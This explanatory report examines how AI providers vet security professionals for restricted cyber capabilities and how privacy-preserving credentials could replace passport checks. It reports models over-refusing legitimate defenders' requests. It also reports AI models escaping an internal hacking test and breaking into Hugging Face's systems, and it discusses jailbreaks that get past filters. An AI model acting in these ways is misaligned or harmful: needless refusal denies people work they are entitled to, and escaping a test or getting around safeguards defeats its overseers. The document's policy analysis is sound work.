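# Privacy-preserving credentials for giving vetted professionals access to restricted AI capabilities across borders

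## Why some AI capabilities are reserved for vetted professionals

AI providers, the companies that offer AI models to the public, block some of what their models can do. For example, a current model can find a flaw in a program and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Providers usually train their models to refuse such work and add filters to stop what the training misses. Security professionals need the same work done for legitimate reasons, so some providers now unlock these capabilities for people they have vetted, mostly by asking for identity documents and employment details.

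Privacy-preserving credentials are a proposed alternative to giving the provider identifying information. A body that already knows the professional would sign a digital statement about them, and the professional would prove to the provider that the statement holds without giving a name. How much the provider loses by not having the name depends on what the vetting is for. The need for vetting arises first from the kinds of requests users make to the AI.

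### One request, two purposes

Security work is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge and tools serve attack and defence. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced the company's vetting programme, gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request might come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or from someone who wants to break into a company that runs it, and the word "my" does not prove that the code belongs to the person asking.

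A filter that checks only the text of a request gives the same answer to everyone who types the same words, so it must either help the criminal or turn away the defender. A stricter setting helps fewer criminals but turns away more defenders. Real requests are rarely identical, and a model can look for clues in the rest of the conversation, but a criminal can write that part too.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI providers' safety filters blocked its own incident responders. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and in July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its infrastructure. The responders first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded events with frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, through the providers' commercial interfaces. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit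 code, and the safety filters, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests. The responders then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

The company added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Those measures do have a limit, though, because attackers can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face can. Restricting a hosted model therefore denies them only what that model does better than open ones.

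Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder had been a combination of its own models, which had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability. It then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. The vetting therefore came after the emergency, and Hugging Face was a well-known company that OpenAI was already working with. A freelancer with the same log and deadline would have had a harder time getting access.

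In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined how three models responded to 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a legitimate defender. The researchers counted evasive and watered-down answers as refusals, and by that measure the models refused 12.2% of the prompts. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for hardening a system, which means closing off its weak points. The models refused prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as prompts without them. The models date from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3), so these percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but Hugging Face's experience suggests that newer models still have the problem.

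The models refused 21.8% of defenders' prompts that included a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), against 11.6% of those without one. When the researchers removed the statement from the refused prompts, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be due to chance, since a model that refuses once does not always refuse again. The refusal rate reached 50% for prompts that combined attack vocabulary with a claim of authorisation, though the paper's other figures imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

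Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat a claim of authorisation as a trick, because attackers so often make it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) disclosed that the attackers had posed as a legitimate security firm doing defensive testing. If a model ignores such claims, it will wrong the honest student, but if it believes them, it will help anyone willing to lie. The provider therefore needs evidence for the claim that comes from someone other than the person making it.

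### From bank customers to model users

Banks have long followed "know your customer" (KYC) rules, under which a business verifies who its clients are before supplying them with particular goods or services. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government extend the practice to compute providers, chiefly the cloud companies that rent out the computing power developers use to train AI models. At the time, those companies did not have to verify their customers' identities, and developers barred by export rules from buying advanced chips could rent access to them instead.

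The proposed checks would apply only to customers whose total computation passed a threshold, set so high that only developers of the largest models would reach it. The cloud company would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chips, which can't be recalled after export, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. A company that hosts an AI model can do the same. But their scheme covered the training of large models and didn't address who uses them afterward.

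In 2025, researchers proposed an approach called differential access, in which providers sort capabilities by risk and decide which defenders should have access to each level. Providers would actively spread low-risk capabilities, vet the users of riskier ones, and restrict the most dangerous to a select few. The argument for giving anyone access to the risky ones is that states and well-funded criminals can steal an advanced model or build their own, and defenders who have never worked with such tools will be unprepared when adversaries use them.

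One scheme from this work was for independent security researchers, who might number in the tens of thousands. Filters would still block most users who asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that a flaw is real. A researcher could get past the filter by going through a know-your-customer (KYC) check and signing in each time. In return, they would accept closer logging of what they did with the model. Candidates might come from universities or from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

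Company programmes such as OpenAI's now follow roughly this pattern and have the same weakness. A security researcher's prompts can contain a client's unfixed security flaws, its network layout, and even its customers' data. A provider that stores those prompts with a copy of the researcher's passport creates a record that intelligence services would want to read.

### Issuers, holders and verifiers

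Any credential involves an issuer, a holder and a verifier. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide from the web standards body W3C, introduces these roles with the example of a graduate who has to convince an employer that their degree is real. The university is the issuer, which has checked something about a person and signs a statement to that effect. The graduate is the holder, who keeps the credential and decides when to present it. The employer is the verifier, who checks what the graduate presents. For restricted AI capabilities, the verifier is usually the model's provider or a contractor working for it.

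A credential contains one or more attributes, each a single fact about the person, such as their degree subject or graduation year. A digital credential also carries a cryptographic signature, which lets the verifier confirm who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. An employer can therefore check a degree without contacting the university, so the university need not learn where its graduates are applying.

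The signature shows that the credential is genuine, but someone other than its rightful holder could be presenting it. Alkhraishi and colleagues liken this to a roadside check, where a police officer compares the driver's face with the photograph on the driving licence. A secret key can serve the same purpose digitally. The issuer writes a matching public key into the credential, and the holder answers a fresh challenge that only someone with the secret key could answer. This ties the credential to a key rather than directly to a person, so someone who borrows or steals the key could still use the credential.

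The driving licence also shows the privacy problem with paper credentials. The officer needs to know only whether the driver may drive, but sees the driver's name and date of birth too. The W3C design lets a holder present only some of the facts in a credential, or combine facts from several credentials in one presentation.

### Four questions behind the word "vetted"

An independent penetration tester with a Brazilian passport who lives in Portugal might want access to a US company's restricted model. Companies pay her to break into their systems before criminals do. She has no well-known employer to vouch for her, and she would rather not send the provider a copy of her passport.

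A penetration tester has good reason to want access to restricted capabilities. OpenAI says that ordinary vetted status for its GPT-5.5 model covers most defensive work, but that authorised penetration testing can still run into refusals, because the tester has to show that an attack works, not just analyse the flaw. In deciding what the tester should prove, the provider has to consider at least four questions, and answering one does little to settle the others.

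The provider might want to know who she is. It can find out through identity proofing, in which an applicant supplies evidence that reliably identifies them. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, sets out guidance on this process. A passport and a selfie can identify her well, but they don't show whether she has ever tested a system.

A professional's qualifications are a separate matter from her current work. The body that set her certification exam, or the companies that have employed her, can confirm what she is qualified to do. Qualifications change slowly. If she passed the exam last year, that is still true when she moves to a different project.

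A penetration tester's authorisation can change overnight, even if her passport and certificate do not. Her client permits her to test certain systems between certain dates, and the day after the contract ends, running the same commands against the same machines may be a crime. The AI provider can approve her as a user of its model, but only the owner of a system can allow her to attack that system. A scheme that checks only her certificate does not establish whether she has permission for the work she is about to do.

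No document proves what a professional intends. In April 2026 a US court sentenced Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin to four years in prison each. Both worked in cybersecurity, Goldberg at a firm that responds to computer break-ins. According to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, they spent part of 2023 attacking companies with ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, and extorted about $1.2 million from one company. Their partner, Angelo Martino, negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims and passed the victims' confidential information to the gangs. The Justice Department reports that he has also since been sentenced to prison. Checks on identity, employment and skill would very likely have cleared all three men.

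Only the first of these four questions requires a name. Privacy-preserving credentials are possible because an examining body can confirm that someone passed, and a client can confirm that someone has a contract, without the provider learning who that person is. But the ransomware case shows that names are useful. Knowing Goldberg's identity didn't reveal his plans, but it allowed the FBI to follow him through ten countries when he fled abroad. A provider that stops collecting names can still check qualifications, but it loses some of its ability to help catch offenders unless the scheme supplies a substitute.

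### Anonymity, pseudonymity and unlinkability

"Without giving a name" can mean several things. Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues (2013) give the usual definitions in *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, an Internet Architecture Board guide for engineers. The guide defines an identity as any subset of a person's attributes that picks the person out in a given context. The subset need not include a name.

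A person is anonymous if an observer cannot pick them out from a set of people with the same attributes, called the anonymity set. A larger set gives more anonymity, and each further attribute a person reveals tends to shrink it. If 2,000 people hold the tester's certificate and she proves only that she holds it, her anonymity set is all 2,000. If she also proves that she lives in Portugal, the set might shrink to 30, and proving that she has a Brazilian passport might leave only her. The provider could then find her name with a quick search of a professional networking site.

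Pseudonymity means using a name that isn't connected to any name others know the person by. The provider might know the tester only as user 7741. It could not tell who she was, but it would recognise her when she came back and could close her account if she misused the model. It could also collect everything she typed, and a single prompt containing her real name would then link her to the whole history.

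Unlinkability prevents the provider from building a history of a user's sessions. Two events are unlinkable if an observer with a particular set of information cannot tell with useful confidence whether they are related. If the tester's Monday and Friday sessions are unlinkable, the provider sees two approved users and cannot tell that they are the same person. This is the strongest of the three protections and the most awkward for the provider, which cannot spot a pattern of misuse spread over many sessions or, without some further mechanism, block someone who has already abused the access.

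That definition applies only within "a particular set of information," so sessions that a provider cannot link from its own records might be easy to link if the provider and the issuer pool their records. Cooper and colleagues also warn that a system's privacy often depends on the whole system, including how the operator runs it day to day. If the tester proves her certificate anonymously but pays for the session with a credit card, the provider still gets her name.

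## How AI companies verify security professionals today

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a programme that unlocks blocked security work for approved people and organisations. Both programmes start by identifying the applicant. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described them as a new centre of power in the security industry, because AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most capable tools. A privacy-preserving scheme would have to give a provider at least as much assurance as these checks do. The checks give providers a lot of information about an individual applicant's identity but fairly little about their profession.

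### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's ordinary models block most security work. From about April 2026 the company made exceptions through two programmes. Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure the most critical software access to Claude Mythos, a more capable family of models. The Cyber Verification Program relaxed the blocks on several other models for vetted professionals, who all received the same level of access. On 6 October the company replaced that level with three tiers, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The terms below come from the programme's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

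| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a reported flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
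| Approved users | No default limit (an individual's approval covers that person alone) | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

All three tiers include the same models but differ in how much the safeguards allow. Some uses are forbidden to everyone, such as extortion, the mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service until it fails.

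An applicant signs in to Anthropic's verification portal and chooses to verify as a business or an individual. She then passes an identity check, describes her security work and accepts the terms. A business also gives its legal name, address and registration number and, for a higher tier, evidence of its professional standing. Anthropic replies by email. A business that requests a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower one while the review continues. Anyone who fails can apply again after seven days. Anthropic sets no target time for deciding Specialized Access applications because it examines each one in depth with the US government.

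On an individual plan, access switches on automatically after approval. In a larger company, an administrator chooses which staff get it. On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator takes up one of the 75 or 25 seats, and a company that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Approval covers only one account, so a company with two Anthropic accounts has to apply twice, even though Anthropic has already checked it once.

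Anthropic's instructions for Defense Access require little information about an individual applicant's job. The listed requirements do not include a certificate or a reference, though evidence that Anthropic can look up independently, such as an entry in a certification directory, speeds up the review. If applicants used a credential that proved a certification without revealing a name, Anthropic would therefore learn less about their identity than it does now, but more about their qualifications.

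The Brazilian penetration tester in Portugal could probably use her passport to verify her identity, since Anthropic accepts physical identity documents from most countries. But penetration testing falls under Red Team Access, which she can't get as an individual. By default, the programme covers only internal use, meaning work on the applicant's own systems or independent bug hunting. Work for clients needs a second approval, and a company officer has to sign off on it.

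She could register a company and apply through it, but a small testing firm without accreditation or comparable proof must have at least two certified testers, and she works alone. Hiding her name would not solve this. Anthropic would also have to decide what a lone professional could show in place of a firm's record.

### OpenAI's route to Daybreak

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement in stages. In April 2025 it introduced an identity check for organisations that build products on its models. Biometric Update, a trade publication on identity technology, reported that an identity document could be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days.

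OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It said at the time that researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. By April, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), the organisations that had signed up included banks such as JPMorgan Chase and security companies such as CrowdStrike. OpenAI had also given a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to government evaluators in the United States and Britain.

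In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen security requests to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives access to models OpenAI trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it released with the new tiers.

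At launch, OpenAI said both tiers were open to approved individuals and organisations. By the end of November 2026, it was taking applications for Red only from businesses, though some individuals may still have access as an exception. At both companies, then, individual applicants can now get only the lowest tier.

Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue users face the same safeguards as any other customer and would need Red approval to get past them.

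Access at the top of the programme has also become more selective. Johnson (2026) reported on 5 November, in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, that OpenAI would first offer GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers, with additional identity and account-security requirements. An organisation that already has Red still needs separate approval for the model.

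Anthropic has widened access for US government bodies. Its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announced on 30 November that verified public-sector security teams could use three of its models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, through Amazon's separate cloud for US government work.

An individual who applies to OpenAI must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and secure the account with a physical key before the identity check can begin. OpenAI says Daybreak is not available in every region.

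An applicant can pass the identity check by Persona, the contractor that checks documents for OpenAI, and still fail verification. In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user complained that support staff could neither escalate the case nor find out what was wrong. Someone apparently on OpenAI's staff replied that the programme did not support retries or appeals.

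OpenAI now offers some applicants another attempt, but support staff still can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some individuals' Blue access while correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. A freelancer who had planned a client's project around the model would have had to do the work without it.

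Organisations apply separately, by filling in a form about who they are, who their main contact is and what they plan to do with the model. On the Japanese version of the form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, OpenAI says it expects these measures, combined with its other safeguards, to reduce the risk of misuse substantially but not to prevent every case. An anonymous scheme should be held to the same standard, rather than being required to stop every dishonest applicant.

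Members give OpenAI data from their sessions as well as identity documents. In late October OpenAI told members that it would start using data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. After protests, a safety lead at the company told Johnson that members could continue to opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse.

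### What approval unlocks

OpenAI tested its access tiers with requests for advanced attack work, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. Security researchers had complained about refusals by its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed 57.3%.

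Blue made almost no difference on this test because it removes only the filters and doesn't change the model's own training to refuse. OpenAI gives the example of a request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password protection and decrypts Chrome's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused both with and without the filters. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

These percentages measure willingness more than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol also did best on a harder exploit-writing test with the standard limit of 300 turns. The general model therefore already has much of the skill that Red users get, but its refusals restrict access to it.

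Blue may still help with defensive work. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio as saying that Blue fixes the gap that had left Hugging Face's incident responders unable to use frontier models. His claim is plausible because Blue covers incident response and removes the kind of filter that had blocked them, but the completion rates can't confirm it because they cover attack work.

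Anthropic's tiers show a similar jump. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, an evaluation with 50 security tasks. For users outside the programme, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks for users with Defense Access and none for users with Red Team Access. In the Red Team tier, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards.

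The tasks that Defense Access blocked were probably outside defensive work, and if so, the tier worked as Anthropic intended. But a penetration tester's work is also outside defensive work, so a tester who applied as an individual would submit her passport for a tier that still blocks most of her job.

### Filters, separate models and removable modules

Anthropic unlocks capabilities by relaxing the safeguards around models that all its tiers share. OpenAI does the same for Blue, but for Red it also trains separate models. A filter setting is easy to change and reverse. A specialised model can accept requests that the general model refuses, but the provider has to train, test and eventually replace it. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its developer interface in February 2027, less than a year after the model's successors began to appear.

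Both methods leave the underlying skill in the model that the public uses. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) points out that filters and refusal training restrict a model's outputs without removing its capabilities. Someone who finds a way around them (a jailbreak) can still use those capabilities. The most secure alternative is to train a separate model for each group of users and leave the dangerous material out of the training data for groups that should not have it. Five groups would need five full training runs, which is too expensive for the largest models.

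Roland and colleagues propose a cheaper method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Each layer of a standard language model contains a large block of artificial neurons, which GRAM keeps as a shared core. Beside the core it adds a small module for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the signal entering the layer, $E_1$ is the core and the other $E_i$ are the modules. The switch $m_i$ is 1 when a module is on and 0 when it is off, and the core is always on.

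The modules learn different things because training updates them selectively. When the model trains on a virology paper, both the core and the virology module process the text. Training always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the network only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so the module ends up with most of the knowledge specific to virology. On general text, training always updates the core and sometimes switches on a random module, so that the core works equally well with or without it. After training, the provider turns on only the modules that a given user is allowed to use.

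To measure how well this works, the researchers compared each version of the model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. They calculated a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training the ordinary model needed to predict a given kind of text as well as the version being tested. A score of 1 means nothing is missing. Ideally, a model would score 1 on permitted subjects and 0 on withheld ones.

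In a small test on children's stories, a GRAM model scored 0.99 on a topic with its module on and 0.61 on a topic with its module off. Separately trained models scored 0.99 and 0.65. Under both methods, models kept much of their ability on withheld topics, which is unsurprising because all the stories share the same simple language.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns. Its modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM roughly matched five separately trained models with a fifth of the training compute. The four modules can be used in any combination, so one training run gives 16 possible access profiles.

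The researchers then tried to restore the withheld subjects by training the models on about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing material. GRAM held up about as well as separate training. A method that tries to erase knowledge after training mostly failed, because the further training brought the knowledge back. Half a million tokens is a small amount of training data, and Roland and colleagues expect a more determined attacker to recover part of the capability even from separately trained models.

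GRAM was better than separate training at removing withheld subjects when half of the training text had no subject labels. It scored 0.60 on those subjects, compared with 0.85 for separate training, where lower is better. In separate training, an unlabelled virology paper counts as general text, so every model trains on it. In GRAM, what the model learns from such papers appears to go mostly into the module that already specialises in virology. This matters because nobody can label a whole training corpus perfectly.

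The researchers also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that removal improved with size. They ran each of the two largest sizes only once, and the 5-billion-parameter model scored unexpectedly high on the subject it was meant to keep. They attribute that score to training settings that behave differently at that size. Commercial frontier models are far larger. GRAM also has not been through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and that training might strengthen or weaken the separation.

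The more serious difficulty for security work is that dangerous and useful capabilities can draw on the same knowledge. Roland and colleagues accept that no method can cleanly separate them when they do. A programmer fixing a memory error needs much of the same knowledge as an attacker exploiting it, so removing the cybersecurity module would probably make the model less useful to both. GRAM could withhold a subject from people without approval, but it could not distinguish between good and bad purposes among approved users.

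None of the three methods needs the user's name. The provider's system only has to determine which filter setting, model or set of modules applies to a request. It currently gets that information from an account that the provider approved after checking a passport. For the unlocking itself, a credential that proved only the holder's tier could supply the same information.

### The passport and the selfie

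Both companies use Persona, a US contractor, to check identities. Persona collects the documents and compares them with the applicant. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, applicants should have a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card with them, along with a phone with a camera, and may have to take a live selfie. The document must be undamaged, legible and in date. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, scans, temporary paper documents, or cards from an employer or a university.

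OpenAI verifies individuals partly through a government document and know-your-customer checks. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI also considers other trust signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI then decides the level of access itself, so a person can pass Persona's checks and still be denied access.

Anthropic is the data controller, meaning it decides how the data may be used and how long to keep it. Persona holds the images. Anthropic says it does not copy them to its own systems but can view them through Persona's platform when needed, for example to review an appeal. It also says it does not train models on them and shares them only with its fraud-prevention contractors or where the law requires.

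This arrangement keeps the passport image out of Anthropic's storage, so a thief who broke into Anthropic's systems would not find it, but the applicant is still not anonymous to Anthropic. OpenAI also uses Persona, so one company may hold the passport images of researchers who applied to either provider. If the tester applied to both, Persona could recognise her. Anthropic's contracts limit what its contractors may do with the data, but they do not make this matching technically impossible.

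Anthropic also refuses digital and mobile identity documents, such as a driving licence stored on a phone, and gives no reason on its help page. Caution makes sense if the phone only displays a picture of the document, which is easy to fake. But many digital documents carry the issuer's signature, which a verifier can check electronically, whereas a camera cannot check a printed passport that way.

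Some of these documents also support selective disclosure, which lets the holder show some attributes and hide the rest. The tester could prove that she is an adult with a valid document without revealing her birth date or document number, whereas a photograph of her passport reveals the whole page. Anthropic's rule therefore excludes the most private identity documents now available. Anthropic could accept them and still require a name by asking only for the name and a match with the holder's face.

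### What the exposed Persona code showed

In February 2026, security researchers found 2,456 files of Persona's source code on a website that anyone could visit. The site belonged to the version of Persona's service that is cleared for use by US government agencies. Persona's build software had left source maps on the server. These files turn a website's compressed code back into readable code.

The code described 269 kinds of check and included features for working with databases of faces and for filing suspicious activity reports with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit. Persona replied that the site held no customer data. Nothing in the discovery shows that an applicant's passport or selfie leaked.

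The files show what Persona's software can do, but not which customers use each feature or whose data passes through it. They therefore do not establish the researchers' further claim that the code is part of a surveillance system that reports on ChatGPT users to the federal government. US law requires banks to report suspicious transactions, so a contractor that serves banks has reason to build a reporting feature even if no AI company ever uses it.

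Persona's reply is limited too, since it covers only what was on that one site. Persona doesn't say there which of its 269 checks it runs on someone who applies for restricted AI capabilities, and Anthropic's description of its own identity check doesn't list them. The tester can read what Anthropic promises to do with her passport, but she can't tell what else Persona looks up once it has her name.

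## Deciding what a credential should prove and who should issue it

Cryptography can protect a fact as it passes from one party to another, but somebody has to check the fact first. The designer of a scheme therefore has to decide which facts make a person eligible for a restricted capability and which body can sign for those facts. Almost nobody is in a position to sign for the most obvious one, that the holder is a security researcher.

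### An occupation without a register

Physicians are easy to credential because nearly every country requires them to hold a licence, and a licensing authority keeps a register of who has one. Commercial services use those registers. Verisys' *Life Sciences*, a sales page from a US company that checks medical staff, advertises automated alerts when a clinician's licence expires or an authority disciplines them. A credential scheme for physicians could use the licensing authority as its issuer and revoke a credential whenever the authority suspends a licence.

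In most countries the law doesn't define security research as an occupation, so no authority admits people to it or removes them from it. A bank's systems administrator and a teenager who looks for software bugs after school may both be right to call themselves security researchers.

A few countries are exceptions. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act requires anyone who sells penetration testing, whether a freelancer or a company, to hold a licence. Malaysia's Cyber Security Act 2024 also requires providers of penetration testing to be licensed. Both laws regulate the sale of a service, so an academic or bug hunter without clients would have no licence to show. Ghana comes closer to the medical model, because its Cybersecurity Act 2020 provides for accrediting individual professionals as well as licensing firms.

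A scheme could accept these licences as evidence, but requiring one would shut out most of the world's researchers. It would have to infer the occupation of anyone without a licence from something other than a register.

### What each kind of evidence shows

Anthropic's evidence list for Red Team Access, the tier that covers penetration testing, is an example of such inference. An established testing firm must show that it is a CVE Numbering Authority, is a full member of FIRST, has a recent CVE credit, or holds an accreditation. (CVE is a public catalogue of software flaws, and FIRST is an international association of incident-response teams.) A smaller firm with none of these needs all of the following: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in attack work, and a recent client reference or redacted document. In-house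 teams must show that their organisation runs a serious security programme and give some evidence of the team's skill. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval.

**Government identity.** A passport shows a name, an age and a nationality. Since few people hold more than one or two passports, checking them also limits how many credentials one person can collect, and no professional evidence does this as well. That is a good reason to keep an identity check even if the AI provider never sees the result. Criminals can get past the check with forged documents or faked video, or by paying someone else to appear in the selfie. The check also excludes people who have lost their papers or whose government will not renew them.

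**Employment.** An employer can confirm that someone works in its security team today. A company email address is weaker evidence, because employees outside the security team have one too. Anthropic asks in-house teams for the team's name, lead and approximate size, and an approved organisation may add only members of that team. An employer's confirmation is out of date the day the person leaves, and the former employer has little reason to tell the AI provider. It can also be wrong from the start if the person was hired under a false identity. US prosecutors have brought several cases over North Korean IT workers who used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies.

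An attacker might instead invent the employer. This is presumably why Anthropic wants a small firm's registration to be a year old, although an attacker could buy a dormant company of the right age. Requiring evidence of employment also excludes honest people who are self-employed. They cannot use a client's approval either, because Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply.

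**Certification.** Certificates come closest to measuring skill. Anthropic's examples are OSCP, GPEN and CREST Registered Tester. The OSCP exam gives candidates about a day to break into a set of practice machines while a proctor watches by webcam. A verifier can detect a forged certificate by checking with the examining body, so hiring someone to sit the exam or buying leaked solutions is more likely to work. A certificate may also not reflect current skill. The original OSCP never expires, so a holder may have passed last month or fifteen years ago, whereas the newer OSCP+ lapses after three years. The course and exam cost well over $1,000, which excludes many people in poorer countries, and many self-taught researchers have never needed a certificate.

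Accreditation applies to firms. CREST accredits testing companies internationally, CHECK covers firms that test British government systems, and FedRAMP recognises assessors of cloud services for the US government. Each shows that outsiders have examined the firm, but none identifies which employee is using the AI system.

FIRST membership has the same limit. Full members are teams, so it also excludes people who work alone. Existing members have to sponsor a newcomer, which makes membership a kind of peer reference. But incident response is defensive, and a good response team may never have done offensive work, so membership is an odd qualification for a tier that unlocks exploit writing.

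**Credited vulnerabilities.** When someone reports a flaw, its CVE entry often names the finder. A credit shows that the person found a flaw and, usually, told somebody who could fix it. Applicants don't need an employer or an exam fee to earn one. Credits are fairly easy to manufacture, because the CVE catalogue includes flaws in obscure hobby projects, and one person can write a bug for a friend to find. AI has weakened this evidence further, since Anthropic's Defense Access is open to bug bounty hunters and a credit may now reflect the model's skill as much as the applicant's. Requiring a credit also excludes many working penetration testers, whose findings belong to clients and stay confidential.

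On Anthropic's list, however, a single recent credit in a firm's own name counts for as much as a CREST accreditation and removes the need for two certified testers. If the Brazilian tester in Portugal registered a company and published her next finding under its name, she would match the list while still working alone. She would then have to attest to the tier's security controls and get separate approval for client work.

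Those security controls include background checks. Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that it has them in place, so the owner of a one-person company would be vouching for themselves. A clean check shows that the records searched contained nothing on the day of the search. The result depends on which countries' records the searcher can obtain, and requiring a clean check may exclude people with old hacking convictions, some of whom now do respected defensive work.

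**Written authorisation.** Only a client's permission relates to the particular job. Anthropic requires in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A smaller firm may submit a redacted statement of work, but the redactions can remove the details a reviewer would need to check it with the client. Someone who looks for flaws in her own copy of a program may not need anyone's permission, so always requiring a client's signature would exclude her.

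A client's authorisation ends with the contract, so it does not belong in a credential that lasts a year. The client could instead sign a separate statement covering named systems between certain dates, which the tester could present with her credential. The provider would then learn whose systems were being tested, unless the scheme hid the client's name.

All of this evidence has to concern the same person. Anthropic requires the name on the evidence to match the person or organisation it is verifying, and wants links to be public, including links to bug bounty profiles. The name connects the passport to the certificate and the certificate to the CVE credit. Under a privacy-preserving scheme, someone still has to check that the names match, but they can do it once, before issuing the credential, and they don't have to work for the AI provider.

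### Life scientists answer to institutions

Biology lies somewhere between medicine and security research. Scientists don't generally need a licence to do molecular biology, but most work inside an institution that an outside body oversees.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical research, sets biosafety rules for the institutions it funds. According to a comparison published by NIH (2026), each institution must currently register a biosafety committee and report changes in its membership every year. Under a draft replacement, the institution would instead give NIH a written assurance, valid for four years, that it will follow the policy. In both cases, NIH deals with the institution rather than the individual scientist. A credential could truthfully state that a scientist works at an institution with a registered committee, but NIH could not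 confirm from that register what the scientist does there. These rules don't cover companies that take no NIH money. The US government does screen individuals who handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, but they are a small minority of biologists.

AI companies have built their biology programmes around institutions too. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. In the form for *Trusted access for biology research*, OpenAI asks the customer to warrant that it has channels for reporting misconduct and basic controls against insider risk. A warranty is stronger than a reference letter because a false warranty puts the institution in breach of contract.

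Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, which announces free and discounted subscriptions, describes a more delegated arrangement in which the company verifies a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a laboratory, who then adds the other members. These subscriptions don't unlock restricted biology capabilities. For those, Anthropic said in the same announcement that it was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants.

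By September 2026, the public terms of Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program limited standard access to a year and high-risk access to about half a year, according to Lavinda's *After the Award* (2026). A credential can apply the same limits through its expiry date.

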